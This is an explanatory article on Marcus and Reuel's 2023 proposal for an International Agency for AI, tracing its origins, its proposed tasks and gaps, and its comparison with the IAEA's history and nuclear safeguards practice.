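# Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel's 2023 proposal for an international AI agency

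## Who made the proposal, and where did the idea come from?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Anka Reuel proposed an International Agency for AI (IAAI) in April 2023 to help govern artificial intelligence worldwide. It was never created. In their Economist article, *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, they called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" body, supported by governments, large technology companies, universities and the public, that would look for technical remedies as well as rules. They cited two precedents, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel. Marcus had already called for an international AI laboratory in 2017, and several academics had called for an international AI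 regulator before 2023.

### The two authors

Marcus came to AI from the study of children. In the early 1990s he worked with the psychologist Steven Pinker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how children learn the English past tense. He compared their mistakes ("breaked") with the output of neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that adjust to examples. In a Carnegie Council interview, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he said the networks worked well on new cases close to their training examples and badly on cases far from them. For a 1999 paper in Science, he played infants strings of syllables such as "la la ta" for two minutes, then changed either the syllables or the pattern behind them. The infants could detect a change in the pattern, which the networks of the day could not do.

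He has pressed the same objection ever since. Deep learning, the technique behind most of the progress in AI since 2012, uses much larger neural networks and far more data, but Marcus thinks it still has the old flaw. In his 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, he wrote that the technique "may well be approaching a wall". That forecast has fared poorly, since GPT-4, released five years later, was a deep-learning system, and so are the models that have since overtaken it. His criticism has held up better on reliability, which was the main concern of the 2023 proposal.

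Marcus also founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016, and then launched Uber's AI laboratory (Joyner, 2017, *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial Intelligence Contrarian*). With the computer scientist Ernest Davis he wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019), which argued that the prevailing methods would not produce AI that people could trust. By 2023 he was an emeritus professor at New York University.

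Reuel was much earlier in her career. She was a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University and a founding member of KIRA, an independent German think tank that promotes collaboration on responsible AI. The Carnegie Council's profile from that period, *Anka Reuel*, lists joint work with members of the Center for the Governance of AI on how to design AI ethics boards. Her later research follows on closely from the technical side of the proposal. According to the Belfer Center's more recent profile, *Anka Reuel*, she published a large collaborative paper, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which lists 89 areas where plans for governing AI need further technical work before anyone can carry them out.

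### A laboratory for machine reading

In July 2017 Marcus published an opinion article in The New York Times, which the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. He called for an international AI research effort modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that states fund jointly. He wanted it to work on machine reading. He wrote that no computer could read as reliably as an American sixth grader (aged eleven or twelve), or follow an instruction to read a story and summarise what it meant.

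Marcus thought the problem too big for universities because a program must be able to parse sentences, combine their content with information from elsewhere, and infer what the writer implied. He estimated that each part would take a single university laboratory a lifetime. Companies had the resources but, he argued, the wrong incentives. Pressure from quarterly results would lead Google and Facebook to concentrate on narrow problems such as placing advertisements or screening videos for offensive content. He said he had experience inside both universities and companies.

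Marcus admired CERN partly for its size, with thousands of scientists and billions of dollars. OpenAI, which then had about 50 staff, seemed tiny to him by comparison. He also liked that CERN had tightly defined projects, such as the search for the Higgs boson, and that its scientists shared their results with the world. He wanted AI to become a public good "rather than the property of a privileged few".

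Marcus was wrong in 2017 about who would pursue the problem. Within six years, companies had taken on general language and made a lot of progress with it. When the CBS programme *60 Minutes* visited Google in April 2023, the company's chatbot Bard produced a 17-word summary of the New Testament in five seconds, according to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*. Marcus maintains that neural networks do not understand what they process, and a fluent summary does not settle that question. His more general claim, that some valuable research will never earn a company enough to be worth doing properly, does not depend on the example of reading, and he used it again in 2023.

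In June 2023, Marcus (2023) recalled in *Controlling AI* that he had proposed a CERN for AI in 2017 "to relatively little response". In October 2023, he described the focus of that proposal as AI for medicine, but the 2017 newspaper article proposed a mission to teach machines to read and mentioned medicine only as one of the grander projects that might follow.

### Earlier calls for a regulator

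The laboratory proposed in 2017 would not have regulated anyone, but other people were asking for a regulator at about the same time. In December of that year, Chidambaram (2017), in *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence*, called for a body under the United Nations covering all applications of AI. His main argument was that restraint has to be joint, because if one country stops developing autonomous weapons while another continues, the first will feel forced to start again. He proposed to pay for the body with a tax on companies whose AI replaces workers, and to guard against the abuse of power with a council like Switzerland's seven-member government. He acknowledged that, as things stood, any single nation could easily overthrow strong rules from the UN.

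A more careful version came from Olivia Erdélyi, of the law school at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky. In the abstract of their 2018 proposal, they called for an "international AI regulatory agency" and urged governments to develop it "with all deliberate haste". In the expanded version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they named it the International Artificial Intelligence Organization and worked out how strong it should be.

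They thought states would probably need a body with powers of oversight and enforcement in the long run, because AI shifts the balance of power between countries and so gives each of them a reason to cheat. But no such body was attainable at the start, because states guard their decisions on national security and nobody could yet say which problems the rules would have to cover. The organisation should therefore begin informally, in a neutral host country, with non-binding guidelines and standards, and become more formal and binding later if its members wished. By 2020 they also conceded that a new body might not be the best choice, since the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies), UNESCO and a Franco-Canadian initiative had all begun work on AI.

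Erdélyi and Goldsmith also distinguished between intergovernmental and non-governmental organisations. A formal intergovernmental organisation is based on an agreement between states under international law. Its members are usually states, and it has at least one organ that can make decisions independently of them. The IAEA and ICAO are examples. A non-governmental organisation has private members and exists under the law of the country where it is registered. It can publish standards and persuade people to adopt them, but it cannot legally bind a state.

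Marcus and Reuel did not say whether they meant a private body or a treaty organisation. "Non-profit" suggests a private body, but both of their precedents are treaty organisations, and one of them sends inspectors into nuclear plants. They wrote that finding the right model would take time. In slides for a 2023 talk at the IMF, Marcus added a note to his call for the agency: "voluntary is a good start; maybe not enough in long run". That is close to the sequence Erdélyi and Goldsmith had recommended, though Marcus and Reuel mentioned none of the earlier academic proposals in their article in The Economist.

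### Spring 2023

By the time of the article, the public was using ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI had released in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next. James Manyika of Google explained this on *60 Minutes* by asking his interviewer to complete "peanut butter and", and the interviewer answered "jelly". A chatbot repeats that step, adding a word or part of a word each time, until the answer is complete.

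Prediction of this sort favors plausible sentences, even when they are false. Engineers call these errors hallucinations. Daniel (2023), in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says ‘hallucination problems’ still plague A.I. tech*, wrote that chatbots "sometimes make stuff up". When Manyika asked Bard about inflation, it recommended five books on the subject. The CBS team found days later that none of them existed. Marcus and Reuel chose a more damaging case, in which ChatGPT falsely linked a law professor to sexual harassment. Developers could not trace such an error to its cause as a programmer traces a bug, which is what people meant by calling these systems black boxes.

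Days after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It also called for new regulatory authorities for AI, independent audits and public money for safety research, but did not specify whether the authorities should be national or international. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) named Marcus among the confirmed signatories, alongside the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Marcus had reservations about the details, but explained in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that he signed because he wanted a slowdown and more research on making AI trustworthy.

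The most dramatic act of regulation came in Italy, where the data protection authority ordered OpenAI on 30 March to temporarily limit the processing of personal data for ChatGPT in the country (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). The authority saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the model, and it objected that the chatbot's answers about people were sometimes inaccurate, according to a reprint of its statement, Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*. On 12 April, the authority announced that it would lift the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month (Garante, 2023, *ChatGPT*). The service came back about a month after the order, according to OpenAI's account in ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

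Marcus and Reuel cited this as a ban, and as a sign of how uncoordinated the world's 37 new AI regulations of the previous year were. That description fits, but a single national regulator also used a privacy law older than ChatGPT to set terms for OpenAI within two weeks. This is some evidence that countries could act without waiting for a global agency.

Marcus and Reuel wrote that the time for such an agency had come, "as Google CEO Sundar Pichai himself said on April 16th", the date his *60 Minutes* interview aired. In CBS News' *The AI revolution*, Pichai asks for regulations, laws against abuse and "treaties between nations". Milmo (2023), in *AI Could Be Very Harmful If Left Unregulated, Warns Google Boss*, reported that he called for a global framework similar to the treaties on nuclear arms. States can sign a treaty without founding an agency, so Marcus and Reuel read more into the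 interview than these accounts support. Pichai had already taken a similar position in January 2020, when he compared AI with the climate and said "You need a global framework", as Carrier Management (2020) reported.

The journalist Robert Wright gave perhaps the clearest explanation that week of why the matter should be handled internationally. Wright (2023), in *The world's very big AI test*, pointed out that harm from AI can cross borders, for instance when someone in one country releases a program that hacks computers everywhere. Yet each government hesitates to restrain its own developers while others do not, for fear of falling behind economically or militarily. This is Chidambaram's argument about countries X and Y, applied to products already on the market. Wright thought the argument held for the AI of 2023, without assuming superhuman machines. He was less hopeful about the remedy,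 because any agreement would require cooperation between the United States and China, which were barely speaking.

### From research to governance

In 2017 Marcus wanted an institution to speed up AI, which he thought was advancing too slowly. By 2023 he thought that companies were spreading unreliable AI faster than anyone could check it, and he wanted an institution that would still do research but also advise on rules. He and Reuel wrote that companies might not have enough commercial interest in building tools to measure misinformation, the same reasoning he had earlier applied to machine reading. By October 2023 he wanted the laboratory itself to focus on safety, and was asking for a CERN for AI safety alongside global governance.

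The main dates in 2023 are these:

- 18 April: The Economist publishes the article. In the same month Marcus gives a companion talk at the TED conference, Marcus (2023), in *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, calling for a global non-profit organisation to regulate AI.
- 16 May: Marcus testifies at a US Senate hearing, where Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supports the idea.
- July: at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, Marcus announces the Center for the Advancement of Trustworthy AI (CATAI), a small organisation to start on the work, with Reuel and the scholar Karen Bakker as collaborators. Marcus, in *Jumpstarting AI Governance*, names the Omidyar Network as its first philanthropic partner.
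- October: shortly before the British government's AI summit, Marcus restates the case for a CERN for AI safety and for global governance, and urges governments to deal with present harms as well as long-term ones.

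## What would the agency have done?

The agency proposed in the Economist article would have advised governments and companies, and built tools for testing AI. Marcus and Reuel gave it no power to compel anyone. Over the next six months Marcus described stronger functions, such as approving new systems before their release, but he wavered over whether a global body or national governments should carry them out.

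### The case for an agency

Marcus and Reuel began with the opacity and unreliability of chatbots, whose errors could recur even after a public correction. After an opinion article corrected ChatGPT's false accusation against the law professor, Microsoft's Bing Chat made a similar error and attributed it to USA Today, reversing what the newspaper had said. In its own analysis of GPT-4, OpenAI had acknowledged 12 serious concerns but had no firm solutions to any of them. These problems are a good reason to regulate AI and fund research on it, but they do not show that the regulator has to be global. Marcus and Reuel also needed evidence that separate national efforts were going wrong.

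Marcus and Reuel wrote that 37 "regulations mentioning AI" had passed around the world in a year, with little coordination. The figure matches one in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, an annual survey of the field. The Stanford researchers searched parliamentary websites in 127 countries for "artificial intelligence" in the local languages and counted the laws that contained the phrase. They found one law from 2016 and 37 from 2022. They left out regulations, which government agencies issue, and hoped to include them in later editions.

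Several of the laws they described would have had little effect on AI companies. A Kyrgyz law set the rules for a creative industries park. A Philippine law created a commission to review the country's education system, and mentioned AI as one of the changes schools had to respond to. The American AI Training Act required a training programme for government officials who buy goods and services. A Spanish law was closer to what Marcus and Reuel had in mind, because it required public bodies to take bias into account in the algorithms they use for decisions, "whenever technically feasible".

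The method can also undercount. As Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025) explains, a huge law such as the US National Defense Authorization Act counts once, however many AI provisions it contains. Italy's order against ChatGPT, which Marcus and Reuel mentioned in the same sentence as the figure of 37, isn't counted because it came from a data protection authority. So the number is good evidence that parliaments were taking an interest in AI, but weak evidence that their rules conflicted.

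Marcus and Reuel also cited American state laws, which were a better example of a patchwork. Stanford HAI counted 21 state laws mentioning AI in 2022, and its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put the number at 49 for 2023 and 131 for 2024. But Congress could override conflicting state laws without another country's help.

Marcus and Reuel argued that the patchwork was bad for companies as well, since no company would want to build a different model for each jurisdiction. According to *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Marcus warned the U.S. Senate in May 2023 that companies might have to train some 190 models, one for every country, "with huge climate impact". That seems exaggerated. A company can train one model that meets the rules of its strictest large market, or it can change the product around the model, for instance by filtering answers or checking users' ages. OpenAI had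 ChatGPT running again in Italy about a month after the order there, which is hardly enough time to train a new model on the scale of GPT-4. Differing national rules cost companies money, but probably much less than training 190 models would.

As evidence of public support, Marcus and Reuel cited a poll that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, had published the day before. *Preliminary Survey Results*, by Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, reported that 91% of the 13,350 people surveyed in the United States and ten European countries in early 2023 agreed that AI "is a technology that requires careful management". Dreksler and colleagues admitted in a footnote that this kind of question invites agreement, and thought the change over time more informative. In the United States, 83% had agreed in 2018, and the share who "totally" agreed rose from 52% that year to 71%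 in 2023.

Concern was clearly growing, but people who trust companies to manage AI carefully could agree with that statement, as could people who want to ban AI. The question did not mention governments, let alone an international agency. The pollsters also interviewed nobody in Asia, Africa or Latin America, which is a problem for a proposal addressed to the whole world.

Marcus and Reuel also argued for acting early. They wrote that, in hindsight, people might have designed the internet better, and that different decisions about privacy and anonymity might have produced less of a culture of trolling. They argued that early choices about AI would be just as hard to undo. A badly designed agency would also be hard to undo. They seem to have felt the tension between acting early and designing the agency well, because they wrote both that finding the right model would take time and that there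 was little time to waste.

### Three tasks

Governments, companies, universities and the public would guide and support the agency. Its purpose would be "collaboratively finding governance and technical solutions" for safe, secure and peaceful AI. Marcus and Reuel named election interference and deadly toxins only as risks, but The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI* listed them among the things the agency should address. Marcus and Reuel worked out three examples, each with a policy side and a technical side.

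| Problem | Policy task | Technical task |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that judge job candidates | Decide what to do about uses that the developer did not intend | Build tools to audit the answers for bias |
| Misinformation | Consider how to penalise people who spread it on a wide scale | Measure how much there is, how fast it is growing and how much AI contributes |
| AI agents such as AutoGPT | Give swift guidance on new kinds of system | Find defences, perhaps an "antivirus" against agents |

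In hiring, people have long agreed that employers should not choose staff by gender, and researchers had found some ways to enforce this in older AI systems that were easier to interpret. By 2023, a manager could paste a candidate's whole file into ChatGPT and ask for a judgement, but nobody could ensure that the answer would be free of bias. Marcus and Reuel called this an "off-label" use, a term from medicine for prescribing a drug to treat a condition that the regulator has not approved it for.

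Marcus and Reuel did not say who would bring such a case to the agency. A labour ministry might, or an employers' association that wanted to know whether its members could safely use chatbots in this way. A rejected candidate probably would not, because she would have no way of knowing that the manager had consulted a chatbot.

The agency could then test the chatbot from outside. Suppose it collects 1,000 job applications and submits each one twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, with everything else the same. If the chatbot recommends an interview for 540 of the "men" and 460 of the "women", the gap of eight percentage points is too large to attribute to chance. Marcus described an informal version of this test in his TED talk. A user told a chatbot her interests and asked it to suggest jobs. It suggested fashion when she said she was a woman, but replaced fashion with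 engineering when she said she was a man.

One such exchange is only an anecdote, so the agency's technical staff would have to run the test for many jobs and languages, and again whenever OpenAI changed the model. The policy staff would have to decide how large a gap is tolerable, and whether the employer or OpenAI should be held responsible for it. Countries' discrimination laws differ on both points.

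The agency could run the test with an ordinary user account. To find out why the chatbot favors men, it would probably need to examine the model's training data and inner workings. It could ask OpenAI for access to both but would have no right to demand it. If OpenAI refused, the agency could publish its results and advise employers to stop using the chatbot. It could not make OpenAI repair the model or get the candidate her interview, because only states have such powers. A state could still use the agency's work. The Spanish law required attention to bias only where that was technically feasible, and a reliable public auditing tool would have made it feasible more often.

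For misinformation, Marcus and Reuel put the technical work first. They wanted automated or semi-automated tools to establish the basic facts, and they acknowledged that existing technology was better at generating misinformation than at detecting it. Measuring how much misinformation there is requires someone to decide what counts as false, and critics of the agency soon objected to giving a global body that job. It also requires data held by social media companies. At the Senate hearing, Amy Klobuchar mentioned a bill that would give researchers access to such data, and Marcus replied that transparency was "absolutely critical". The agency could have asked the companies to open their records but, unlike Congress, could not have forced them to. Penalties for spreading misinformation would also have been a matter for national law.

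The agency was to support work on tools for measuring misinformation, because companies might see too little profit in them. This is the most convincing part of the design, since a company has little reason to publish figures on how much its own product adds to misinformation. The work would not have needed a treaty, since an independent institute with funding and good engineers could have begun at once.

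The third example was AutoGPT and BabyAGI, programs that were only weeks old. A user gives such a program a goal, and it has a language model break the goal into steps and carry them out, using the result of each to choose the next. Marcus and Reuel worried that amateurs could now assemble unreliable AI systems that controlled other unreliable AI systems. In the TED talk, Marcus added that scam artists might use such systems to deceive millions of people at once. The article quoted Marek Rosa, head of the AI company GoodAI, who asked how to improve security in a world with billions of AI agents.

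The agency would have kept experts on call to give quick advice on inventions like these. But Marcus and Reuel also wanted governments, companies and the public around the world to take part, and consultation on that scale is slow. A small expert panel allowed to publish under its own name would have reduced the delay. It could have done less about AutoGPT being free software that anyone could download and alter. With a commercial chatbot, the agency could at least have tried to persuade the company that ran it.

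### What the article left open

Marcus and Reuel left out a lot that a government would want to know before joining the agency, though an opinion article is too short to include a constitution, and they called the design "an enormous job".

The agency's legal form matters most because much else depends on it, but Marcus and Reuel left it unsettled by calling for a non-profit and citing two treaty organisations as precedents. In a treaty organisation, states normally vote and provide the funding, and they can agree to admit inspectors, although negotiations may take years and companies and universities have no vote. A private non-profit can admit anyone and start within months, but companies are free to ignore it. Marcus and Reuel wanted a private body's broad membership while pointing to an agency with inspection rights. Marcus drew on ICAO, CERN and the IAEA in 2023. The Economist's *A global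 agency to oversee AI is a tall order* described ICAO as mainly a standards-setter, CERN as "a research outfit" and the IAEA as "a nuclear cop".

Marcus and Reuel did not say who could join, how members would vote, or what would happen if China or Google stayed out. They thought no solution could succeed unless both governments and companies supported it, which comes close to giving each side a veto. They also wanted the world's publics to have "a seat at the table", but did not explain how to choose their representatives.

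The agency would also need money to support research that companies neglected, but Marcus and Reuel wrote only that it should have "support from governments, big business and society". In the discussion after his TED talk, Marcus was open to basing the agency on the United Nations, a group of states or philanthropy. Less than two weeks after the talk, he wrote in a post, "Philanthropists, we need your help." Money from technology companies would have endangered the agency's neutrality. By June 2023, Marcus was "really, really worried" about regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves, so he wanted independent scientists and ethicists involved. This fear is hard to reconcile with the proposal for an agency that could not work without the companies' consent.

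The article also has no provision for access to models or for sanctions, although it calls for tools for "effective auditing". Marcus himself complained in the same June article that outside scientists could not see how GPT-4 worked or what data OpenAI had used to train it.

### How Marcus filled the gaps

In his TED talk, Marcus still wanted one global body for both governance and research, but he went further than the article by giving examples of what governance might require. Companies would release a model in phases, as drug makers test a medicine on small groups before large ones. Before releasing it to 100 million people, they would have to present a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. TED's summary of the talk describes the body as one "to regulate the tech". This is a different kind of institution from the one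 in The Economist, because phased release works only if somebody can refuse permission for the next phase and enforce the refusal.

At the Senate hearing, Marcus suggested a neutral international body like CERN, but for AI safety. Senator Dick Durbin, who assumed CERN was an "international arbiter of nuclear research", asked which American agency could respond to the dangers. Marcus answered that the country probably needed a new Cabinet-level organisation, because there were so many risks and dealing with them required so much technical knowledge. Durbin then asked how an international body would get the authority to regulate fairly. Marcus said this was "probably over my pay grade". He hoped the United States would take the lead, which is in some tension with his demand for neutrality, although he added that the body had to involve the whole world.

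The measures Marcus put first at the Senate hearing did not depend on an international body. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what two or three reforms they would make if they were king or queen for a day. According to *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, Marcus first proposed a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one a new medicine must pass at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can be sold. He then proposed "a nimble monitoring agency" to follow developments. In a TechCrunch interview the same week, he described an "FDA for AI" in which a company would run one trial, then another, and release its system widely only once the benefits clearly outweighed the risks. Asked whether he would like a role in "this AI agency", he replied that whatever people built should be "global and neutral, presumably nonprofit". At that point he does not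 seem to have distinguished the body that would approve AI systems from the global one.

Marcus did separate the international agency from approval before deployment later in May, in his slides for the IMF, *AI isn’t over yet nor yet in the right place*. He made five suggestions: an agency in each country, an International Agency for AI that would be voluntary at first, approval before widespread deployment, auditing afterwards "with government backing", and the involvement of scientists. The slides also sketched a good and a bad future. In the good one, the world had formed the global agency by the end of 2023.

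Marcus's fullest design was for a national regulator. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, his June answers to written questions from senators, Marcus (2023) proposed that a small release for research should need little more than registration. For a large release, the company would submit a safety case, and outside experts would evaluate it and could request more data or further safeguards. Audits would continue after release, and the government would require companies to comply. He suggested the FDA's organisation chart as a starting point, with directors for different kinds of AI or different risks. He gave the global agency a single line in his list of recommendations, describing its job as "to coordinate international policy".

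The June version makes more sense than the TED version, because national governments already have courts and inspectors. But it weakens one of the reasons for having a global agency, because companies would face even more national regulators if every country set up its own FDA for AI. The comparison with medicines suggests that companies could manage this. A drug company seeks approval in many countries and sells the same drug in all of them, so separate regulators would not necessarily require 190 separate models.

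Marcus also wanted the regulators to agree on substance. GZERO Media's *Regulating AI* reports his view that every nation should have an AI agency or cabinet-level post, and that safety standards should be the same in every country. Identical standards require more than coordination, because someone has to write them and governments have to accept them even when they would have chosen differently. He did not explain what would happen if the American regulator approved a model and the European one rejected it.

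In October 2023 Marcus quoted the April definition of the agency in full and wrote that a new proposal by the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others mirrored it in many ways. He was now more specific about research. He wrote that no one could guarantee that a language model would stick to the facts or that users could not trick it into unethical answers, and that AI had no reliable way to foresee the harm its advice might do. He thought Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles, was the best idea available but still inadequate. He also repeated his 2017 argument for a joint laboratory, but now wanted it to work on safety.

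In April, research was half of the agency's purpose. By October, Marcus was writing about the laboratory and global governance as separate ideas, without saying whether one organisation would do both. If the laboratory stood alone and national regulators handled approval and audits, the global agency would have had little to do except help governments coordinate their policies.

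## Does the nuclear precedent hold?

The IAEA was the stronger of the article's two precedents. Marcus and Reuel wrote that 81 countries unanimously approved the agency's statute, "with inspection rights", in response to the deep fears that nuclear weapons sparked at the end of the Second World War. The number is right, but the vote came eleven years after the war and followed the failure of a much bolder plan. The inspection rights are also narrower than the phrase suggests. The comparison works fairly well for a treaty that limits the largest AI training runs, but poorly for the problems they wanted their agency to tackle.

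### Eleven years of negotiation

In March 1946 a group of American advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would have had a world monopoly in most of the major areas of atomic energy, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The advisers did not believe a ban on nuclear weapons would work, even with inspectors, so they wanted the authority to own the dangerous materials and run the plants itself.

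The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations that June with one major change, "immediate and certain" punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and discussing checks afterwards. Baruch forced a vote at the end of December and won ten to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without the Soviet Union. The French negotiator Bertrand Goldschmidt, in *When the IAEA was born*, recalled that the first Soviet reactor had started up four days before the vote. The UN commission gave up in 1948, after more than 200 meetings.

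The IAEA grew out of a more modest idea. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would collect uranium and fissile material (the kind that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) from the leading nuclear countries and distribute it for peaceful uses. The agency would check only the material it handled, and neither superpower had to give up its weapons or open its plants. Even so, the Soviet Union held out for almost two years and agreed to take part only after the United States announced it would go ahead regardless.

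Twelve countries drafted the statute in early 1956. At the full conference that autumn, India objected fiercely to the agency's proposed control over plutonium produced in other countries' reactors. Goldschmidt and a Swiss colleague narrowly saved the conference by writing a compromise that let countries keep the plutonium they needed for their research and reactors. The 81 nations approved the statute on 23 October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957 (IAEA chronology, 2016). By then 26 countries had ratified it, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017).

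Marcus and Reuel quoted the purpose of the IAEA's statute as being to "promote safe, secure and peaceful nuclear technologies". Those words come from the *History* page on the agency's website, not the statute, and Marcus and Reuel reused most of them to describe the AI agency they proposed. Under Article II of the statute, the IAEA's first aim is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and its second is to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not serve any military purpose. The founders wanted to spread nuclear technology and required countries that received it to accept inspection, an exchange that Marcus and Reuel did not propose for AI.

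Marcus and Reuel's agency looks more like the Atomic Development Authority, which was also meant to combine research with control. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American advisers of 1946 thought that a body concerned only with enforcement would not know enough to recognise new threats. That is a good argument for having researchers and policy staff in one organisation, as they wanted. But the authority was never created, so it provides no evidence that the combination works.

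The statute needed 18 ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from a list of five countries (Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States), so no single country on the list could block the agency by staying out. Marcus and Reuel insisted that both governments and companies take part, which was a much more demanding condition.

### How inspectors count nuclear material

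For most countries, the obligation to admit IAEA inspectors comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, rather than from joining the agency. The agency's statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" they need, but only for projects the agency has assisted or where the parties have asked for safeguards. Article III of the NPT, quoted in Hiroshima for Peace's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, requires each member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA. Such an agreement is called comprehensive because it covers all the nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities.

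By 30 June 2025, 191 states had a safeguards agreement of some kind, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). During 2024, the IAEA made more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

The core of nuclear inspection is bookkeeping. A state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and the operator of each plant records every receipt and shipment. Inspectors compare the records with what they can count, weigh and sample, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. It should have 520 kg. If the inspectors measure 512 kg, the operator has to explain the 8 kg difference, which could be a measuring error, a mistake in the records or a theft.

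The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is eight kilograms. Its safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb, if it had everything else ready.

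| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days if already metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound, 1–3 months in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same as for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

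Inspectors need to visit more often where the conversion time is short, because they have to notice a theft before the thief can turn the material into weapon parts. The thresholds also depend partly on money. George Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. Adopting that figure would oblige an underfunded IAEA to inspect about twice as often. Still, the disagreement is over a factor of two, and the physics of plutonium will not change.

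Checking a state's records cannot reveal material it never declared. Iraq had a comprehensive agreement and still ran a secret weapons programme, which was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. A tutorial by the American non-profit NTI lists Iraq, South Africa and North Korea among the cases that showed the agency needed stronger tools. The IAEA began work on them in 1993, which led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states can choose to accept. States that accept it report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and admit inspectors to more places. Inspectors can then look for signs that a state's declaration is incomplete, as well as check that it is correct. In mid-2025, 144 states had a protocol in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not.

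Safeguards apply differently to the nuclear-armed states. The five that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) have "voluntary offer" agreements, under which each lists the facilities it is willing to open and the IAEA chooses among them. India, Israel and Pakistan have agreements covering only specified items (Energy Jobline, 2025). Several delegations complained about this inequality in 1956 and, Goldschmidt wrote, likened safeguards to neo-colonialism.

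The nuclear analogy has a serious problem because the IAEA's inspectors mainly try to stop countries without the bomb from acquiring it. Marcus and Reuel were worried about OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, which already had the technology and were based in the United States, the most powerful nuclear-armed state. An AI agency that closely copied the IAEA would inspect data centres in countries such as Norway but let the United States and China choose which of their own to open to inspectors.

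### What inspectors could do in Iran

An inspector who finds a breach reports it to the IAEA's director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board must call on the state to correct the breach and report it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state does not comply, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for materials back, and the agency can suspend the state's privileges as a member. The agency cannot impose a fine or force its way into a plant. The Security Council can order sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and Baruch had wanted to prevent such vetoes.

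Iran shows how much inspections depend on the state's consent. It belongs to the NPT and has a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that the agency had been investigating possible undeclared nuclear material there for years and that its Board asked for a full account by spring 2025. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. That November, IAEA head Rafael Grossi (2025) told the Board that inspectors had returned and visited many of the undamaged facilities but still lacked full access.

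The situation got worse in 2026. In June, Grossi insisted that inspections were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). In September, he told the IAEA's General Conference that the agency had been forced to withdraw its inspectors. Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu* reports that they had verified nothing on the ground in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June.

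Iran's stock includes uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At that level, about 42 kg of uranium contains the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. Inspectors can measure such a stock accurately, but only on site. In North Korea, which has tested nuclear weapons since 2006, the agency can only stay ready to return "if and when requested", in the words of its *Safeguards in 2025*.

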